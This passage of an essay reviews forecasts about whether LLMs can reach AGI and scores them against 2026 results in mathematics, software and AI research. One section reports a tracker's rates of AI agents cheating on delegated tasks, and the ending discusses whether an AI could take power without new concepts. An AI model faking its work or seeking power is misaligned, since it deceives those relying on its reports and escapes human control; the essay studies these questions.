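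Alex also doubted that automating AI research would require learning of this depth. Statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and he thought these could yield many improvements to AI. Byrnes expects LLMs to help as search engines and programming libraries do, with people doing most of the work of inventing the next paradigm. He adds that it would not matter much for his safety research if LLMs invented it instead. This would affect timelines, though, because LLMs could then bring about AGI soon even if they could not become AGI themselves.

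### Does reinforcement learning escape the argument?

One reader asked why Byrnes wrote as if LLMs learned only by imitation, when developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted he had been sloppy, but he holds that no training method can teach a model with fixed weights to do what a large learning algorithm does over millions of updates.

He also thinks that reinforcement learning has added less than people suppose. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may produce only a verdict of right or wrong. As further evidence, he notes that chains of thought are still mostly readable. Reinforcement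 learning usually rewards the answer and not the wording, so he would expect a model transformed by it to write something closer to random tokens.

In a made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of doing some task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. Measured by how much each stage narrows the possible behaviours, imitation contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning 10. Users would notice the reinforcement learning far more, because it turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

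Counting bits has the same weakness. A commenter argued that pretraining fills a model with facts about pastries and towns, while a small later change might reshape its reasoning and goals. Byrnes broadly agreed. The count supports his view that LLMs depend on human concepts, but it can't show that further reinforcement learning will never produce new ones. He cites AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself, as proof that reinforcement learning can build knowledge on that scale. He says only that LLM training isn't doing this today.

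Byrnes still believes there is a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do and LLMs never will. He admits he finds it hard to turn this belief into predictions about future LLMs, so most new results can't be clear evidence for or against it.

### Turning context into weights

If fixed weights are the problem, developers could change them. The commenter mishka pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the AI company Sakana published in February 2026. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without retraining all of it. Developers normally produce one through many rounds of training. Sakana instead trained a second network to read a document and generate the extra weights immediately, so the model can use the document's contents without keeping them in its context window.

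Byrnes liked the idea but did not count it as "real" continual learning. By that he means a process that can install new ways of thinking, build on its own earlier results without obvious limit, and discover things nobody has shown it. A method that stores a document's contents might do none of these. Another commenter asked whether much larger sets of extra weights could do them. The linear algebra test would help here too, since researchers could convert the textbooks into weights and see whether the model can then extend the subject.

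Developers could also have LLMs work on problems, then train the next version on the best results. Byrnes agrees that this would be continual learning, since the weights change, but he predicts that a closed system of LLMs could not produce useful new concepts and absorb them. When a reader mentioned a new system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he replied that it relied on software to check its proofs, while human mathematicians worked without such software for most of history. He ended the discussion by saying that time would tell.

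Seth Herd, who has written about memory in LLMs, thinks they might become better than humans without continual learning in Byrnes's sense. He also thinks some learning in the weights is easier to add than people assume. Training on new material can damage a model's older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but he says this rarely happens when a local copy learns only the skills needed for one workflow. The writer he was answering preferred to keep new information in notes, and proposed having a model do one task, write notes and use them on a second task, with training that rewards it for success on both.

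Byrnes would say that such systems only combine concepts the model already has. That may be enough for many jobs. His argument is strongest for work that requires a new field of knowledge, and gives much less reason to expect these systems to fail at work that requires a few hundred new facts about a company.

### How soon, and how suddenly

Byrnes holds his guess of 5 to 25 years loosely. He doesn't rule out a longer wait, or a shorter one, since LLMs went from nonexistence in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He is more definite about what happens once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive and close to AGI. He expects superintelligence to need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and to arrive within two years. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

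He expects this because the new AI, unlike LLMs, could not start by copying human abilities. It would have to build up its abilities itself, as AlphaZero did, and would attract little attention until it did something LLMs could not. By then, he thinks, the hard research would be nearly finished. He also thinks one consumer graphics card could train it, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into the largest LLMs of 2022.

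Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker versions to come first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, in which case a company with large data centres would build one long before someone with a graphics card could. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs or imitation learning to get useful results sooner. He estimates that even in Go, going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power.

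Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated whatever Bob said would learn less than someone who asked Bob what he meant. His timeline also starts only when the new AI surpasses LLMs, so a long period of weaker versions would not refute him.

Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might consist of about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each one was probably useful by itself. Researchers might therefore get close to AGI with a few of them and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts would not look impressive. He may be right, but the simplicity of the cortex doesn't establish it, because the genome could easily hold 20 innovations.

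#### What the history of machine learning suggests

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a similar case for gradual change in the comments under Ruthenis's forecast. In one public contest, programmers cut the time needed to train a small LLM by a factor of 15 using 21 separate innovations, or about 14% more speed from each. Ruthenis had cited the transformer as a sudden leap. Kwa answered that it followed a series of earlier inventions, and that the trend in models' prediction errors did not jump when it arrived, though the slope may have changed by less than a factor of two. He estimated that progress would have to speed up about eightfold for a discovery in 2033 to lead to a takeover within a year.

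Ruthenis replied that new technologies often come from a different line of research, as cars did not come from improving horses. Kwa accepted this but noted that the cars of 1910 were only slightly better than horses. Ruthenis then suggested that an invention usually remains a poor prototype and spreads only once it is slightly better than what people already use. Performance would then seem to improve smoothly even when the method is entirely new.

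The history therefore supports Byrnes's expectation that the next paradigm could remain obscure until shortly before it overtakes LLMs, but it gives little support to his claim that the new AI would then become superintelligent within two years.

#### Scott Alexander's estimate

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, the wait may not be long. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected the next advance of that size in about nine more years. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, so he expected an advance as large as that in about 16 years.

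The rule can be written as a formula. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than x further years is

P(wait > x) = t / (t + x).

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that the breakthrough comes within three years is 25%. With t = 16, that chance reaches 25% after about five years and four months.

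The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. It uses no information about how close researchers are. The result also depends heavily on which breakthrough you count from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the chain-of-thought models of 2024, and with t = 2 the same formula gives a 25% chance within eight months. Even if the formula gets the timing right, one more advance of the chosen size may not be enough for AGI.

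Alexander thinks the wait is probably shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AIs will increasingly help them. He also expects less delay after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and that the data centres now exist.

Taken at face value with t = 9, the rule gives a 36% chance of a breakthrough within 5 years, 38% between 5 and 25 years, and 26% after that. Byrnes gives the middle range a higher probability.

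Alexander also argues that companies will not gamble on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes where it left off. That would require one of those proposals to work. Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, which researchers have been trying to understand for decades.

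## How the forecasts compare with results through 2026

Most of the checkable forecasts come from Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* and his comments under it in March 2025. Two were due by the end of that year. The others concern the 2030s, or what LLMs will ever do, so they can't be confirmed yet, though events could refute them early.

| Forecast | Result so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I mostly expect FrontierMath to be beaten by EOY 2025" | By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the main problem set in December 2025 | Missed: he expected too much of LLMs |
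| His remaining doubts about the bear case will "evaporate by this year's end" | In October 2025 he still gave other outcomes 20% | Missed |
| LLMs will probably not solve Millennium Problems | Navier–Stokes (September 2026) and the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Missed |
| On whether longer reasoning will lead to "math being solved": "I expect it won't" | In October 2026 OpenAI reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems | Undecided |
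| Reports of AI "autonomously producing innovations" will prove "misleading or cherry-picked" | An Anthropic model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input in October 2026 | Missed, unless an innovation has to contain a new concept |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring "nothing paradigm-shifting" | GPT-6 was out by September 2026 | Undecided: nobody has agreed on a test |
| Reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | In 2026 LLMs still did far better on software tasks that are easy to check | Undecided, but holding so far |
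| No "autonomous 10x engineers" by the 2030s | In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, and engineers directed and reviewed it | Undecided |

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. Ruthenis thought it was "not that difficult", though he conceded that it might remain unsolved for years. In 2026 his errors were in the opposite direction.

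In March, Donald Knuth called Claude's solution to his open problem an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, OpenAI published results that an early version of Astra, its next model, had produced on ten more open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi) quotes the company's estimate that the tokens would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

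On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Problems then open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite values. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had found.

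OpenAI had assigned all six problems to an unreleased model a week earlier without expecting it to solve any. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work alone used about 130 billion output tokens and cost millions of dollars. Checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, took another 17 hours.

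The result also started a dispute over where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the model learned part of the approach that way, people supplied more of the judgement than the announcement suggests.

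On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That is an extraordinary output, but some enthusiasts had expected far more and were further off than Ruthenis. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had predicted that AI would settle about 99% of current open questions by the end of 2026.

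### New concepts, or only answers

In a post on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ruthenis calls all AI-generated mathematics so far "conceptually stale". He describes the results as counterexamples and similar constructions that are very laborious to assemble but use known pieces and approaches. He sees no equivalent of "move 37", a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. New concepts can be small, so he finds it telling that LLMs solved a problem as big as Navier–Stokes before producing even a minor new concept.

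Byrnes replied with a way to recognise a new concept. When the best mathematicians do great work, everyone else has to learn new ways of thinking to read it, which can take months. But he thinks a mathematician with the right background can see at once what an LLM did, unless the model explains it badly or its developer keeps the reasoning private.

Bad explanations are common enough to matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a proof with pages of routine preparation before its key step, which he found technically interesting but which was presented deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He was confident from the Lean version that the proof was correct, but that version didn't help him understand it. Readers could easily overlook a new idea in such a proof.

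A proof by GPT-5.4 Pro in number theory is better evidence against Ruthenis. Since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős, everyone working on the subject had begun by translating the problem from analysis into probability. The model stayed with analysis and used a well-known function efficiently but counter-intuitively. A mathematician compared this to a chess opening that people had overlooked out of habit and taste. The function was not new, but AlphaGo's move 37 did not need a new concept either. Ruthenis uses two standards, and a surprising use of familiar tools can meet one but not the other.

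The 3-SAT result fits his description less easily because it is an algorithm, not a counterexample. 3-SAT asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Many results in computer science assumed that no method can avoid exponential growth, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October with algorithms whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

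The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By Byrnes's criterion, this is evidence against a new concept, since experts absorbed the result without months of study. But that criterion has little to do with importance, because the algorithm overturned an assumption that a whole field had relied on.

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Byrnes had used the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, to explain how a better AI paradigm could exist without anyone having found it. His example still works, because human mathematicians had not found the insight needed for a proof in more than 160 years. But researchers can now use AI to search for a better paradigm too.

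Mathematicians remain divided about AI. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay that predates the Navier–Stokes proof, compares the best AI results to the work of PhD researchers and puts the models far below experienced academics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that some mathematicians are excited by the proof, while others worry that AI will weaken human understanding. One sceptic on LessWrong would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from LLMs' reasoning and building further theory on them. The autumn results are only weeks old, too recent for mathematicians to have done this.

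### Software and AI research

LLMs' time horizons grew faster in 2026 than some specialists expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written by a METR employee, reviews forecasts made that January. The forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low by early March.

The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, where the author had expected a factor of four. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would manage four working weeks on the easily checked ones. In this kind of software, LLMs can probably pass Wyeth's easier test, a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. But on tasks picked at random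 from inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's. Ruthenis had predicted this sort of gap.

Easy checking does not explain everything, though. A METR note from August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, compares the pace of public discoveries before and after LLMs began contributing. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The data-transfer tool cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and Firefox went from 210 to 342 by early August. But seven measures of optimisation progress showed no clear acceleration, even though a program can time a faster algorithm as easily as it can test for a vulnerability. One of the seven was the contest to train a small LLM quickly, which Kwa had cited as an example of gradual progress. AI had made five credited contributions there, a fairly small share of the total.

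The note offers several possible reasons, including that developers spend more on finding vulnerabilities and that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. METR later saw some of Anthropic's private information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

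According to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code output therefore passed "10x" long ago, but it is not a good measure of useful work. The increase has come with only about twice the progress, although progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

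None of these figures shows a model working as an engineer on its own. Anthropic's engineers direct Claude and review what it writes. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but people supervised that work and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. METR measured how fast the models improve with human researchers still at work. The forecast could still be literally true because it included the word "autonomous". Ruthenis had also called claims of tenfold productivity "greatly overstated", and that judgement has held up less well for well-specified programming.

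The gains can be much smaller outside the large companies. Arcadia Impact's alignment team built a system of AI agents to speed up its own open-ended safety research. In October 2026, the team reported in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* that the system had not made its researchers faster and was mainly useful for collecting examples of how such systems fail. One team's result is weak evidence of what a better system could do.

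### Work without supervision

Someone who delegates a long project to an AI agent needs to know that it did the work and didn't fake it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, shows how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
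| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long project. If a project consisted of 20 separate tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs would cheat at least once in 57% of projects. At a rate of 0.8%, it would do so in 15%. Sceptics can cite the 57% figure, but the spread between models also suggests that developers can train most of the cheating away, so the figure is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

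Tests in which AI runs a whole business are still small. Wiblin, who recorded his survey on 3 July, describes simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and he lists why as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. A café is far smaller than the company in Byrnes's test, which would have revenue of $1 billion a year. Until someone runs longer trials, evidence about whether models can work independently for months will mostly be extrapolated from software.

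### How the sceptics responded

Wyeth changed his mind the most, and he did so before the biggest mathematical results of 2026. By late 2025 he thought that the model of LLMs he had published that February was not holding up well. He had underestimated how far reasoning models would improve and doubted that reinforcement learning would work so well on them. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, he conceded a bet with Kokotajlo about task lengths. He now considered very short timelines more likely than not, and began moving to research that could yield results sooner.

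A long-time advocate of the view that LLMs need to update their weights to learn properly, apparently Wyeth again, later made a similar admission to Byrnes. The advocate still held the view but said that its naive implications had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards betting that small changes, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. He also saw no principled reason why a model that could update its weights could not learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm.

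Byrnes still holds his theory but admits that it is a poor guide to particular results. In his reply to Ruthenis, he suspected that in 2021 he would have done badly at predicting how far LLMs would get in mathematics and hacking. He still thinks LLMs could never have developed language, science and the global economy from nothing, as people did. He also asked Ruthenis not to count him among researchers who had found LLMs useless for original work, because he had not seriously tried them for it. Another commenter proposed a variant of his linear algebra test, with general relativity as the missing subject.

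Ruthenis has changed his view of LLMs more than his conclusion suggests. In March 2025 he expected them to be very useful tools and nothing more. He now thinks they can become superhuman without obvious limit at hacking, "workmanlike" mathematics and the research that improves LLMs, and that their effect may rival that of the industrial revolution. But he has seen almost no new evidence since 2022 that they can lead to the Singularity, meaning runaway progress far beyond human ability.

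His reason is that only skills with automatic checks can improve without people. Other skills improve through larger models, which companies cannot build much faster, or through examples that skilled people prepare. LLMs that automate AI research would then speed up the kinds of progress that researchers already know how to measure, while the rest would still depend on people.

Several readers doubted that this makes current AI safe. One objected that keeping thousands of agents on course through the Navier–Stokes work looked like long-term strategy. Others asked why an AI would need new concepts to take power, when individual people have done so with old ones. Byrnes leaned towards thinking that an AI would need new concepts to cause human extinction, but did not find this obvious. Ruthenis agreed that an AI might not need true creativity to take power, but thought it would need to be competent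 at long-term planning in a way that LLMs are not. Without that competence, he thought, a takeover attempt would probably end in a disaster that leaves survivors.

He also wrote that if he is wrong about mathematics and LLMs can produce new concepts there without limit, they may be able to do so in other fields, including AI research, and could then invent the paradigm that replaces them. He thought the evidence was against this, but his post does not discuss the 3-SAT algorithm or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
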